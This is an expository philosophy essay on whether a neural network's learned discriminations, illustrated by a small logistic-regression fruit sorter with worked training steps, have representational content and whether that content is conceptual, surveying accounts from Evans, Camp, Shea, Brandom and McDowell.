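# Learned discriminations in neural networks and content without concepts

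## What a learned discrimination is, and what is asked about it

A discrimination is a reliable difference in response to things that differ in some respect. A pigeon that pecks at red discs and ignores green ones discriminates red from green. A vending machine that accepts one size of coin and rejects the rest also discriminates, but it was built to do so, while the pigeon had to learn. Artificial neural networks learn their discriminations too. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe these networks as computing systems, loosely inspired by brains, that learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network trained on enough labelled photographs will put cats in one class and dogs in another, and one trained on fruit will separate the ripe from the unripe.

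Inside such a network, ripe fruit produces one internal state and unripe fruit another. Some philosophers would say the first state means something like "this is ripe". Others would say it is just a number that rises in response to ripe fruit and has no meaning. Those who think the state does mean something must also decide whether the network has a concept of ripeness, or whether a state can stand for ripe fruit in a system without that concept. The dispute depends on a few words that people use loosely in ordinary speech.

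### Aboutness, content and vehicles

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the room cools, and at, say, 19 degrees it closes a switch that turns on the boiler. The thermostat therefore discriminates rooms below 19 degrees from warmer ones. Anyone can check this with a thermometer, without settling whether the bent strip represents the temperature.

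Intentionality is the property of being about something, in a way that allows for error. Despite how it sounds, the word does not refer specifically to intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* traces it to the Latin *tendere* and the picture of the mind as a bow that one can aim at different targets, and credits Franz Brentano with bringing the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. Brentano was puzzled that the target need not exist. For example, one can admire Sherlock Holmes even though he does not exist, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if Caesar exists.

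The clause about getting it wrong matters because "meaning" also has a weaker sense that leaves no room for error. *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* (Crane, 1998) gives the examples of clouds meaning rain and smoke meaning fire. If a stage machine fills a hall with smoke and someone shouts "fire", the mistake is in that person's judgment, not in the smoke. Causal theories of content try to explain the intentionality of minds in terms of simple regularities like these, and Crane reports that they have had great difficulty with misrepresentation, in which a state represents things as they are not. Most accounts treat the possibility of misrepresentation as a mark of genuine intentionality.

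Unlike smoke, a map has correctness conditions. If a walker's map puts the bridge north of the mill, it is correct in that respect only if the bridge does lie north of the mill. The content of a state is what the state represents, and it fixes the conditions under which the state is correct. The vehicle is whatever carries the content, such as ink on paper for the walker's map or lit pixels for the same map on a phone. A tear across the paper damages the vehicle but represents nothing about the landscape. In a neural network, the candidate vehicles are patterns of activation, the numbers that its units take on when an input arrives. A researcher who measures those numbers has found possible vehicles but still needs an argument that they carry a particular content.

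The content of a belief can be given by a that-clause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. The words after "that" could stand alone as a sentence, and they express a proposition, something true or false that other people can also believe, doubt or hope for. The map of the bridge and the mill has correctness conditions, as a belief does, but no obvious that-clause gives its content. Unlike a belief, the map also depends on people who draw and read it.

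Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, define content more widely, so that it covers desires as well. On their definition, a state's content determines what would satisfy the state. Buffy's belief that Elvis is dead is true if Elvis is dead, and Dizzy's desire to drink a martini is satisfied if she drinks one. A desire cannot be incorrect, however, even if it is for a martini that confers eternal life. States that sort fruit are satisfied when they are correct, as beliefs and maps are. Buffy's belief is correct even though Elvis no longer exists, so a missing target does not by itself make a state incorrect.

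The word "representation" needs care in discussions between philosophers and engineers. As Millière and Buckner point out, machine-learning researchers often use it for any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input. Every working classifier contains many representations in that sense, which leaves the philosophical question open.

### The fruit sorter

A very small network is enough to show how a discrimination comes about. It has two inputs, both between 0 and 1: the redness r of a piece of fruit and its softness s. It combines them into a score,

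z = 4r + 2s − 3,

and passes the score through the logistic function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The numbers 4 and 2 are the weights, and −3 is the bias. A given increase in redness raises the score twice as much as the same increase in softness.

A fruit at (0.9, 0.5), which is red and fairly soft, has a score of 3.6 + 1.0 − 3 = 1.6 and an output of about 0.83. A fruit at (0.2, 0.4) has a score of 0.8 + 0.8 − 3 = −1.4 and an output of about 0.20. If the machine sends everything above 0.5 to the "ripe" chute, only the first fruit goes there. The output is exactly 0.5 where the score is zero, which means 4r + 2s = 3. On a chart of redness against softness, this equation is a straight line called the decision boundary, with "ripe" on one side and "unripe" on the other.

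Statisticians call this method logistic regression. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) treat the output as the probability that the input belongs to the class, so 0.83 would be the probability that the fruit is ripe. They acknowledge that this involves an interpretation. It doesn't change the arithmetic, but it treats z as the logarithm of the odds, which are about five to one for the first fruit, rather than as just "any real-valued number".

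### How training produces the discrimination

Training sets the weights automatically. It needs a set of labeled examples, here 1 for ripe and 0 for unripe, and a loss, which measures how far an output is from its label. Jurafsky and Martin use the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(output) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − output) when the label is 0. For the first fruit, whose label is 1, the loss is −ln(0.832), or about 0.18. If the label had been 0, the same output would have given a loss of about 1.78.

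The gradient measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. For this kind of unit, the gradient for each weight is the error (the output minus the label) times the input that the weight multiplies. For the bias, it is the error alone. Training moves every weight a little way against its gradient, and the learning rate sets how far.

The first fruit has a target of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The output minus the target is 0.832 − 1 = −0.168. Multiplying this by the inputs gives a gradient of −0.151 for the redness weight (0.9 × −0.168), −0.084 for the softness weight (0.5 × −0.168) and −0.168 for the bias. Each gradient is then multiplied by the learning rate and its sign reversed, so the redness weight rises by 0.076, the softness weight by 0.042 and the bias by 0.084. The output for the same fruit is now 0.855, a little closer to 1.

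The step has a side effect. It also raises the output for the second fruit, which should be low, from 0.198 to 0.217. A further step on the second fruit, with target 0 and the same learning rate, undoes the damage:

| | Redness weight | Softness weight | Bias | Output for (0.9, 0.5) | Output for (0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.000 | 2.000 | −3.000 | 0.832 | 0.198 |
| After a step on the first fruit | 4.076 | 2.042 | −2.916 | 0.855 | 0.217 |
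| After a step on the second fruit | 4.054 | 1.999 | −3.024 | 0.835 | 0.196 |

After both steps the two outputs lie slightly further apart than at the start. Training repeats this over many examples, and the discrimination is the accumulated result. A single example can push a weight in the wrong direction. Jurafsky and Martin start a classifier of film reviews with all its weights at zero and show it one favourable review, which contains three positive words and two negative ones. The weight on negative words rises to 0.1, and it would take unfavourable reviews to bring it below zero. For a network as simple as the fruit sorter, the loss has no local minimum worse than the global one, so small enough steps lead towards the best available weights from any starting point. This is not guaranteed for networks with more layers.

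The update rule uses the inputs, the output and the label, and has no term for ripeness. The label matches the fruit's ripeness only as well as the labeler could judge it.

### Hidden layers and points in a space

Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as stacked logistic regression classifiers, and the stacking makes new discriminations possible. Suppose an orchard mixes two varieties, one good to eat when red and firm and the other when green and soft, while anything red and soft is rotten and anything green and firm is unripe. No straight line on the chart separates the good fruit from the bad. Logicians call this pattern exclusive "or", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that networks without an intermediate layer cannot learn it. Adding two hidden units between input and output makes the discrimination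 possible. The first switches on when r + s exceeds 0.5 and the second when r + s exceeds 1.5. Unripe fruit, at (0, 0), turns on neither unit, and rotten fruit, at (1, 1), turns on both. The two good kinds, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), turn on only the first. When the hidden units' activations are plotted as new coordinates, both kinds of good fruit therefore land on the same point, and a straight line can separate it from the points for rotten and unripe fruit. Training can find such hidden units through backpropagation, which estimates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error at the output and adjusts the weights leading into it.

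A deep network has many hidden layers, each with hundreds or thousands of units. The list of activations across one layer is an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network as a large set of trained dispositions that take one region of inputs to the output "train", another to "cherry", and so on. As in the fruit sorter's table, but on a larger scale, an adjustment that helps one disposition can spoil another. Shea considers it a significant discovery that training could find weights to serve hundreds or thousands of them at once. He locates a network's representations in patterns of activation across whole layers, not in single units. If the states that do the sorting have content, the vehicles are most likely points or regions in these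 spaces.

### Two questions

The question of whether the sorting states have any content is clearest when the sorter fails. Suppose someone feeds the original fruit sorter a ripe fruit of a variety that stays green, at (0.1, 0.9). The score is −0.8, the output is 0.31, and the fruit goes down the wrong chute. If the output has the content that the fruit is probably unripe, it misrepresents the fruit. If the output is only about a certain mixture of colour and feel, it may be accurate, and the sorter fails because that mixture is a poor guide to ripeness. If the output has no content, the machine has failed to do its job, as a leaking bucket does, but no state inside it was incorrect. Choosing between these descriptions requires a theory of what gives a state its content, and in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the general question of which theory is right for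 artificial neural networks.

The other question is whether the content, if there is any, is conceptual. Concepts are the constituents of thoughts, and accounts differ on what having one requires. A belief's content depends on how the believer thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of someone who believes that his car is in the driveway. Particle physics could describe the same state of affairs, but that description would misreport his belief because he doesn't think of the matter in those terms. The theory of nonconceptual content holds that some states, unlike beliefs, can represent the world even though their bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what they represent. An observer's use of the word "ripe" to describe the sorter's output does not show that the sorter has the concept.

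A machine's lack of concepts does not show that its internal states have nonconceptual content. *Content, illusion, partition* (2001), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that refrigerators and messy rooms may well lack concepts, but that their states are physical, not mental, and so have no nonconceptual content either. The paper also requires that a state with such content represent something for a subject. By contrast, Morgan and Piccinini argue that brains contain representations in a clear sense, and that mindless systems such as plants contain them in the same sense. Before anyone examines its weights, a fruit sorter could count as containing representations on a view like theirs and be excluded on the stricter one.

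There are four possible answers. The sorting states may have no content, and simply vary with the fruit and control the chutes without getting anything right or wrong. They may have nonconceptual content, and represent the fruit as being a certain way even though the network has none of the concepts needed to specify that way. They may have content between nonconceptual and conceptual, which has some marks of conceptual content but lacks others, and often involves sorting things into kinds. Or the network may have a concept of ripeness and use it to represent the fruit as ripe.

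## What having a concept requires

Whether the fruit sorter has a concept of ripeness depends on what having a concept requires, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, separates this question of possession from several others that researchers discuss under the same heading. These include what makes something the concept of apples and not of oranges (individuation), how thinkers acquire concepts, and what goes on in their minds or brains when they use one. A scan of someone reading the word "apple" may help explain how people use the concept, but it doesn't show what a person must be able to do to have it.

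Khalidi places accounts of concept possession between two poles. Minimalists require an ability to tell things apart and some ability to combine representations, so on their view babies and animals can have concepts. Intellectualists require language and other higher cognitive abilities.

### Sorting Fs from non-Fs

On the least demanding account, which requires even less than the minimalists do, a creature has the concept of F if it can reliably sort Fs from non-Fs.

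Much of the research on animal concepts comes close to this usage. Shea (2024) points out in *Concepts at the Interface* that this research investigates whether animals can categorise and generalise in useful ways, for example by telling "same" from "different". A researcher might train a pigeon to peck when two pictures match, then show it new pictures. If the pigeon still pecks at the matching pairs, the researcher may credit it with a concept of sameness. The pigeon doesn't have to explain its choices, so the same kind of test works for babies and fruit sorters.

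The idea also has a long history in philosophy. Brandom (2008), who opposes it, calls classification the master idea of a traditional approach to concepts. In that tradition, a term classifies Socrates as human, a judgment classifies humans as mortal, and logic classifies the inferences that connect such judgments. Paul Churchland's more recent view has similar consequences for machines. In *Two Kinds of Concept*, an online discussion between philosophers, Piccinini recalls it as the view that concepts are patterns of connection weights in a neural network. On this view, the fruit sorter's two weights and bias would be a candidate for a very small concept.

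The usual objection to the sorting account is that it gives a thermostat a concept of cold, since a thermostat reliably sorts cold rooms from warm ones. Brandom finds this unacceptable because the thermostat does not understand its own response, even if the click of its switch may mean something to the people in the room. He concludes that responding differently to different things is not enough for conceptual classification.

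A defender of the claim that sorting is enough for having a concept can add conditions. The creature might have to learn the discrimination and extend it to new cases, which would exclude the thermostat but not the fruit sorter. Colin Allen also asks that an animal be able to detect some of its own errors. These conditions are sensible, but adding them means giving up the claim that sorting is enough. The other option is to accept that thermostats have concepts. That isn't contradictory, but "concept" would then no longer help explain how a person's thinking differs from a thermostat's switching.

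The way a creature sorts things also doesn't settle which concept it has. In an orchard where all the ripe fruit is red and soft, a machine that responded to ripeness itself would sort the fruit the same way as the fruit sorter. The two machines would differ on the variety that stays green, so even on the sorting account the fruit sorter has a concept of ripeness only in orchards where colour and feel are good guides. Elsewhere it has, at most, a concept of a certain mixture of redness and softness. Khalidi gives ripeness as an example of a concept that doesn't seem to be just a cluster of perceptual features, although people who have it may also know that a red fruit is probably ripe.

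### Recombining

People who can think that an apple is ripe can usually think other things about the apple, and can think of other things as ripe. In 1982 the British philosopher Gareth Evans made this a requirement, which he called the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau quote his formulation in *Varieties of the generality constraint*. It says that someone who can think that a is F must have the conceptual resources for thinking that a is G, "for every property of being G of which he has a conception". They add that Evans meant the object to vary as well as the property. He placed the thought that a is F where two series of thoughts cross, one varying the object (a is F, b is F, c is F) and the other varying the property (a is F, a is G, a is H).

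With two objects and two properties, the constraint gives a small grid:

| | Ripe | Bruised |
|---|---|---|
| The apple | The apple is ripe | The apple is bruised |
| The pear | The pear is ripe | The pear is bruised |

Someone who can think that the apple is ripe and that the pear is bruised must also be able to think that the apple is bruised and that the pear is ripe. They don't have to believe all four, since the constraint concerns only what a person is able to think.

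Evans's reason is his view that thoughts are complexes of abilities. Thinking that the apple is ripe exercises an ability to think of the apple and an ability to think of something as ripe, and both can be used in other thoughts. Someone with ten abilities of each kind can think a hundred thoughts, whereas a creature whose abilities did not recombine would have to acquire each one separately. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument about neural networks on a closely related property, systematicity. According to Clapp and Duhau, Fodor treats systematicity as a fact about minds that needs explaining, while Evans sets his constraint in advance as a condition that any theory of thought must meet.

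The fruit sorter does not come close to meeting this condition. Its output varies with whatever fruit is on the belt, and no part of its internal state stands for the apple as opposed to the pear. Suppose an engineer gives it a third input, for dark spots, and a second output, for bruising. The machine can now flag any fruit as ripe, bruised, both or neither, and an observer could fill in all four cells of the grid by watching it. But the belt, not the network, determines which fruit each output concerns. The network can respond "ripe" without having any way of thinking of the apple, since its states would be identical for an apple and a pear that were equally red, soft and spotted.

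Ordinary adults may not meet Evans's generality constraint either. It requires that someone who can think that two is prime and that Caesar crossed the Rubicon can also think that Caesar is prime, and it is unclear what that thought would be. Evans excluded such combinations by requiring that the predicate suit the subject, but he still conceded that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

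One reply is to weaken the requirement. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) raises objections to two arguments for Evans's strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. Clapp and Duhau show that the constraint's strength depends on what counts as being able to think something, what counts as thinking it, and how many recombinations the thinker must manage. Strict answers to all three questions make the constraint implausible, and lax answers make it trivial. For instance, if giving an output counted as thinking and a single recombination were enough, the fruit sorter would pass by giving a high output first for an apple and then for a pear.

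### Thinking about what is absent

Elisabeth Camp's *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) weakens the recombination requirement and adds another. A thinker must be able to entertain many, though not all, of the recombinations of what she can represent, and she must be able to do so when the things represented are not present. Philosophers call this second condition stimulus-independence. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, summarises Camp's concepts as "spontaneously, systematically recombinable representations".

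An ape that reaches for a ripe fig in front of it may only be responding to the fig. If the ape sets off in the morning towards a distant tree because the figs there should be ripe by now, it is representing ripe figs when none are in sight. An ape that could also represent other fruit as ripe, and figs as unripe or out of reach, would have concepts by Camp's standard, even if it had no words for them.

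The fruit sorter meets neither requirement. With nothing on the belt, redness and softness are both zero, the score equals the bias of −3, and the output is about 0.05, so the machine classifies the empty belt as "unripe". This is still a response to a current input and involves no thought about an absent fruit.

Quilty-Dunn objects to stimulus-independence as a condition on having concepts. He finds the notion of dependence on a stimulus unclear, and he sides with Fodor, who holds that concepts are representations of a certain sort and in principle require no particular mental abilities. He also interprets evidence about perception as showing that the representations people and animals use to track objects are made of concepts, have propositional structure, and develop before their bearers can use them in inference. A creature could therefore have a concept in its visual system and be unable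 to do anything else with it.

Camp's defenders can accept that vision contains such representations and still ask what anyone gains by calling them concepts. A creature that can't use a representation outside vision can't use it to plan or to compare absent things, and Camp's conditions pick out creatures that can. The objection does show that a scale from few abilities to many leaves out theories like Fodor's and Quilty-Dunn's, in which the form of an internal state matters more than what its bearer can do with it. The fruit sorter does no better by their standard, because its output is a single number with no parts that could recur in other thoughts.

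### Working in general-purpose thought

Shea requires more of a concept than Camp does. In *Concepts at the Interface*, he uses "concept" for the freely recombinable elements of the thoughts people have when they deliberate. By deliberation he means effortful, step-by-step thinking that draws on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information.

Shea's example is someone wondering what sport to play this week. The concept of sport is one component of that thought. It also gives the thinker access to stored facts, such as that ultimate frisbee is easy to take up, and to systems for movement and feeling, which can simulate what a game would involve and how enjoyable it would be. The thinker can weigh all of this together and decide. In a related article, Shea (2022) distinguishes two ways in which a concept provides information. The concept of Paris lets a thinker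 retrieve the belief that Paris is the capital of France, but often the thinker has to run a simulation instead. A concept is an interface because it connects general reasoning to these more specialised resources.

Shea goes further than Camp by requiring that the elements combine in a general-purpose way. The brain's map of places has parts that recombine, and an animal can use such a map to plan a route to somewhere it can't see, but the map suits only certain kinds of content. On Shea's account, concepts combine almost regardless of what they are about, which is why a reader can understand his invitation to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown.

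Shea also explains why categorising is not enough for having a concept. English speakers hear a sharp difference between certain speech sounds, so something in them must sort those sounds into categories. They can do this without any representation of the sounds that they could use in deliberate thinking. Linguists do form concepts of speech sounds, but people don't need those concepts to hear speech.

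Shea uses "concept" for the components of deliberate thoughts because he needs a term for them and thinks no other word fits as well. Someone who studies animals might object that this excludes abilities that seem worth calling conceptual, such as learning an abstract relation like sameness and applying it to new things. Shea agrees that such abilities are important and sometimes sophisticated. He says he is pointing to clear cases, not offering a definition, and he leaves open whether the same representations occur elsewhere, for instance in the visual tracking of objects. If they do, the representations that interest Quilty-Dunn could involve concepts in Shea's sense too.

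Pointing to clear cases leaves borderline ones unsettled, such as a creature whose representations recombine freely but which rarely stops to think. The fruit sorter is a clear case because it has one trained disposition, which leads from two inputs to one output, and nothing its "ripe" state could combine with.

### A place among reasons

The most demanding account comes from a tradition that began with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Brandom, who belongs to this tradition, often introduces his own version by asking how a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" in the presence of red things differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Wanderer quotes the question in *Parrots*.

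According to Brandom, a person who calls something red differs from a parrot trained to make the same noise because she grasps what follows from the remark. She understands that if something is red, it is coloured and not green all over. She can give reasons for calling it red, and she may take the remark back when she notices that the lamp above it is red. The parrot has learned when to make the noise but draws no conclusions from it. Brandom credits Sellars with the central idea, that a response has conceptual content only if it plays a role in making claims and in giving and asking for reasons. On this view, grasping a concept means having practical mastery of the inferences that involve it.

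This ties concepts to language. As Brandom (2018) explains, reasoning needs contents that can both serve as reasons and need reasons themselves, and he takes such contents to be expressed primarily by declarative sentences. It also means that nobody can have just one concept. A speaker who understands "red" must also understand "coloured" and "green", whereas a machine could meet the sorting account's condition for redness alone.

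John McDowell shares the commitment to language but, according to Temple, has a different concern, which is to explain how an experience can be a reason for believing something. When a gardener sees that a pear is ripe, her experience can justify her belief that it is ripe. McDowell concludes that concepts are already at work in her experience, before she makes any judgment. Brandom denies that concepts can play this role in experience, but neither philosopher would say that a blackbird looking at the same pear has the concept of ripeness.

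Many readers see the blackbird as the best argument against both of them. Human babies learn a great deal about objects before they speak, and apes solve problems that seem to require thought, so it is strange to say that none of these creatures has any concepts. Brandom can reply that he isn't denying them an inner life. He distinguishes sentience, the awareness that people share with many animals without language, from sapience, which depends on reasoning, and he uses "concept" for what sapient creatures have. This answers the charge that he treats animals as thermostats.

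Brandom's account does less well at explaining development, because everyone who now reasons in words was once a baby who couldn't. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus challenged his colleagues to show how conceptual capacities grow out of nonconceptual ones. Temple reports that McDowell and Brandom both reject the challenge, and he thinks Brandom ends up with two forms of human awareness that can contribute nothing to each other. Temple's remedy is to drop the requirement of language, use Camp's notion of a concept, and explain separately what is special about human rationality. Brandom can keep his distinction without this remedy, but he then doesn't explain how a babbling baby becomes able to argue.

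The fruit sorter is in the same position as the parrot. An output of 0.83 causes the "ripe" chute to open, but the sorter draws no conclusion from that output and can't infer that the fruit will soon spoil. If someone hung a red lamp over the belt, the redness readings would rise and more fruit would go into the chute. The sorter couldn't treat the lamp as a reason to doubt its outputs.

### How much of the dispute is about the word

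The accounts differ on whether a given creature has a concept. In the table, the ape is assumed to be able to tell ripe figs from unripe ones, and nothing is assumed to be known about the parrot except what it says when it sees ripe fruit.

| What a concept of ripeness takes | Fruit sorter | Parrot that says "ripe" | Ape that plans a trip to distant figs | Adult who sells fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
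| Sorting ripe from unripe | Yes, where colour and feel are good guides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evans: recombining it with all one's other concepts | No | Not shown | Only if the ape recombines very widely | Yes, or very nearly |
| Camp: many recombinations, and use in the absence of fruit | No | Not shown | Yes, if the ape also recombines | Yes |
| Shea: free recombination in deliberation | No | Not shown | Only if the planning is general-purpose | Yes |
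| Brandom: mastery of what follows | No | No | No | Yes |

If the sorter's output represents a fruit as ripe, then on the sorting account the machine has the concept needed to specify this content, so the content is conceptual. On every other account in the table, the machine lacks that concept and the content is nonconceptual. The machine's weights and outputs are the same under every account, and only the standard for having a concept changes. The ape's representation of distant figs can also be conceptual for Camp and nonconceptual for Brandom. The term "nonconceptual" ranges from applying to very little at one end of the table to covering everything that a creature without language represents at the other.

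Disagreements about whether a skill is conceptual can be partly terminological. Piccinini, for example, believes that people have implicit concepts, which store information about the typical members of a category and work without language. When a participant in a discussion asks how these relate to the skilled, unreflective coping that Dreyfus calls nonconceptual, Piccinini answers that the difference is partly terminological, since he would call the same skills conceptual. Edouard Machery, who takes part in the exchange, thinks that psychologists and philosophers misunderstand each other in the same way. Psychologists use "concept of dogs" to mean the body of knowledge that people retrieve when they categorise dogs and reason about them. Philosophers use it to mean whatever allows a person to have beliefs and desires about dogs as such.

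Even if everyone agreed on what "concept" means, some of the dispute would remain. Whether a creature or system can recombine one of its states with others is a factual question, and experiments can provide evidence about it. Beck (2012), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, considers this question for analogue magnitude states, the rough representations of quantity that people and many animals have. An animal may be able to tell 10 from 20 and 11 from 22, because the ratio is large, but be unable to tell 10 from 11. It can then represent 10 as fewer than 20 and 11 as fewer than 22, but can't recombine these representations to represent 10 as fewer than 11. Beck concludes that such states have nonconceptual content, and that whether a mental state has such content is largely an empirical matter. His conclusion depends on using Evans's constraint as the test for concepts,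 but the animal would be unable to recombine these states whichever test we used.

How the abilities depend on one another is a further empirical question. If apes turn out to recombine their representations widely and plan with them, someone who reserves "concept" for speakers can keep using the word that way but will have to explain the planning in some other way.

Piccinini also disagrees with Dreyfus about whether skilled coping involves internal representations. Piccinini thinks it does, and he insists that this disagreement has nothing to do with labels. The same disagreement can arise over the fruit sorter, and no account of what it takes to have a concept will resolve it.

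## How a state can represent without its bearer having concepts

The fruit sorter lacks the concept of ripeness on all but the most lenient accounts of concepts. Its output could still represent a fruit as ripe if a state can represent something for which its bearer has no concept. Gareth Evans introduced this idea into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which also contains his generality constraint. He was thinking of perception in people and animals, so the arguments that grew out of his work rarely mention machines, and some depend on abilities the fruit sorter lacks.

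### Evans on informational states

Evans held that perception, memory and testimony all involve informational states, which he treated as more basic than beliefs. Such a state can persist even when the person disbelieves its content. For example, someone who knows that two lines are equally long may still see one as longer.

Evans's main example is hearing where a sound comes from. Bermúdez and Macpherson explain in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* that, for Evans, a state has spatial content only if the animal uses it to guide its movements, as a rat does when it swims towards a noise. It is not enough for the state to vary with the direction of the sound. Auditory input gains its content, he wrote, "by being linked with behavioural output in, presumably, an advantageous way". Evans had in mind the complex and flexible links found in animals. The fruit sorter's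 output is connected to behaviour only by a single fixed link, the opening of a chute, and the advantage goes to the owner of the orchard.

Evans thought that some informational states are not experiences. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do much better than chance when an experimenter makes them guess what is there. Evans concluded that information becomes conscious experience only when it feeds into "a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system". Bermúdez and Macpherson object that blindsight doesn't support this conclusion. It may show that information fails to reach a person's reasoning because she doesn't experience it, but it doesn't follow that a creature that can't reason in this way has no experiences. Both sides accept that a state can have content without being conscious, so the fruit sorter would not have to be conscious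 for its output to represent something.

### The conceptual constraint

We can't properly report a man's belief about his parked car in terms of particle physics, because he doesn't think of the car that way. The principle behind this is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conceptual constraint, which says that we can specify the content of someone's belief or statement only with concepts that person has.

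The constraint rests on two ideas. The first is that a description of what someone believes or perceives should be faithful to how she takes the world to be. The second is that how she takes the world to be depends on her concepts. Nonconceptualists about perception accept the first idea but deny that a perceiver's concepts limit how she can perceive the world. An infant, for example, may see a ball as round, blue and within reach even if she lacks the concepts "round" and "blue". An adult has to use those words to describe how the ball looks to the infant.

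Some philosophers lift the constraint for all mental states. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Few believers have any concept of a possible world, so even ordinary beliefs have nonconceptual content in this sense. On this view, the term "nonconceptual content" no longer distinguishes perception from belief.

In *The nonconceptual content of experience*, Crane also defines nonconceptual content by the concepts its bearer doesn't need, and he applies the definition even to a tree with 70 rings. If the rings represent that the tree is 70 years old, their content is nonconceptual, since the tree has no concept of a year. Crane assumes that the rings have content only for the sake of the example. If a drought leaves an extra ring, a forester who counts the rings may get the age wrong, but it isn't clear that the tree has made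 a mistake. The definition makes it easy for a state's content to count as nonconceptual, but it doesn't help us decide whether the state has content.

Crane's definition concerns the concepts a bearer has, but *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* argues that it should concern the concepts the bearer uses in having the experience. Opening a German bank account requires an address, but this reveals little about what a bank account is. Similarly, someone might need a concept to form beliefs from an experience without using the concept in the experience itself. The distinction matters for people, who have many concepts they aren't using at a given moment, but not for a network that has no concepts.

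### Different states or different contents

"Perception is nonconceptual" can mean two things, which Heck distinguishes in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* as the state view and the content view. The distinction goes back to Heck's work of 2000. On the state view, a person can be in a perceptual state with a certain content without having the concepts needed to specify that content. On the content view, which is stronger, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content.

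The state view fits the everyday idea that people believe what they see. If a woman sees that her cup is yellow and believes that it is, the content of her perception may also become the content of her belief. On the content view, something has to turn the nonconceptual content of her perception into the conceptual content of her belief.

José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2007 that the state view cannot be defended without the content view. Supporters of the state view claim that having a belief requires having certain concepts and having a perception does not, so they must explain the difference. The natural explanation is that beliefs and perceptions have different kinds of content, which is the content view. A supporter could reply that they play different roles in the mind, but Bermúdez would then ask why only one of those roles requires concepts.

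Josefa Toribio reached a similar conclusion in 2008 by requiring that a description of a creature's state be faithful, meaning that it fits how the creature takes the world to be. How a creature takes the world to be depends on its abilities, so it would be unfaithful to credit a creature that has no concepts with conceptual content. If a creature can perceive something without having the relevant concepts, the content of that perception must therefore be nonconceptual.

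In reply, *Nonconceptualism and content independence* (Sanhueza Rodríguez, 2021) defends a version of the state view that does not mention perceptual content: an experience is nonconceptual if having it does not require any particular concept. Some philosophers think that perceiving puts people in direct contact with objects instead of representing them. If they are right, experiences could be nonconceptual in this sense without having nonconceptual content, and Toribio's inference would fail. Sanhueza Rodríguez also replies to Bermúdez that the surroundings shape perceptions by acting on the senses, but no such process fixes what a belief is about, so concepts have to fix it.

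This is a reasonable defence of the state view as a claim about human experience. It is less useful for the fruit sorter because it works by setting aside whether the state represents anything, which is the point in dispute there. Toribio's argument applies more directly. If the sorter has no concepts and its output has content, describing that content as conceptual would violate faithfulness.

### More shades than concepts

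The best-known argument for nonconceptual content comes from Evans's remark that people can distinguish more shades of colour than they have colour concepts for. It runs as follows:

1. A person can see the difference between two very similar shades, such as red27 and red29 on a paint chart.
2. Her experience represents the exact shade of each chip, so a faithful description of the experience must specify that shade.
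3. Unless she is a colour expert, she has no concept of red27 or red29.
4. The content of her experience therefore goes beyond her concepts.

John McDowell rejects the third premise. A customer looking at the chart can think "that shade", and this thought is as precise as her experience. The demonstrative concept "that shade" relies on the sample in front of her, so she doesn't need a name for every shade. When she then judges only that the chip is red, she moves from a precise concept to a vaguer one, not from nonconceptual to conceptual content.

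Sean Kelly objects that if the customer has a concept of the shade, she must be able to recognise it when she sees it again, which he calls the re-identification condition. People are often bad at this. She may see that two chips side by side differ, then walk to the next aisle and be unable to say which one matches a tin of paint. She would then see finer differences between colours than she can remember, and so would see shades of which she has no lasting concept.

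McDowell himself describes the ability behind "that shade" as an ability to recognise, so Kelly's objection works against his version. Bill Brewer revises the requirement of re-identification, and Philippe Chuard argues that demonstrative concepts do not require it in any form. These changes protect the reply to Evans, but the shorter the time for which the customer can use her "concept", the less it differs from simply seeing the colour.

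Another difficulty is that the customer seems able to point to a shade in thought only because she already sees it. If so, her experience must have its content before she forms the demonstrative concept. Brewer answers that having the experience consists in having a content that includes that concept, so neither comes first. Even if he is right, showing that she has a concept for every shade would only block the argument from grain. To show that experience is conceptual, he would also have to show that she could not see the shades without those concepts.

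Heck thinks the argument supports only the state view. The customer's lack of a concept of red27 shows that she can see the shade without one, but not that her experience has a different kind of content from her beliefs. Heck reads Evans as pointing to a deeper difference, that colour concepts group similar shades together while visual experience presents only exact ones.

### Perception as a reason for belief

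McDowell thinks experience is conceptual mainly because he thinks it could not otherwise justify belief. He argues that one state can be a reason for another only if both are conceptual. On this view, the look of a yellow cup could support a woman's belief that the cup is yellow only if her experience had conceptual content.

Brewer asks how a perceiver can recognise her experience as a reason for a belief. He argues that if the experience has conceptual content, she already grasps what it supports in having it. If the content is nonconceptual, she seems to need something more to see that it counts in favour of the belief.

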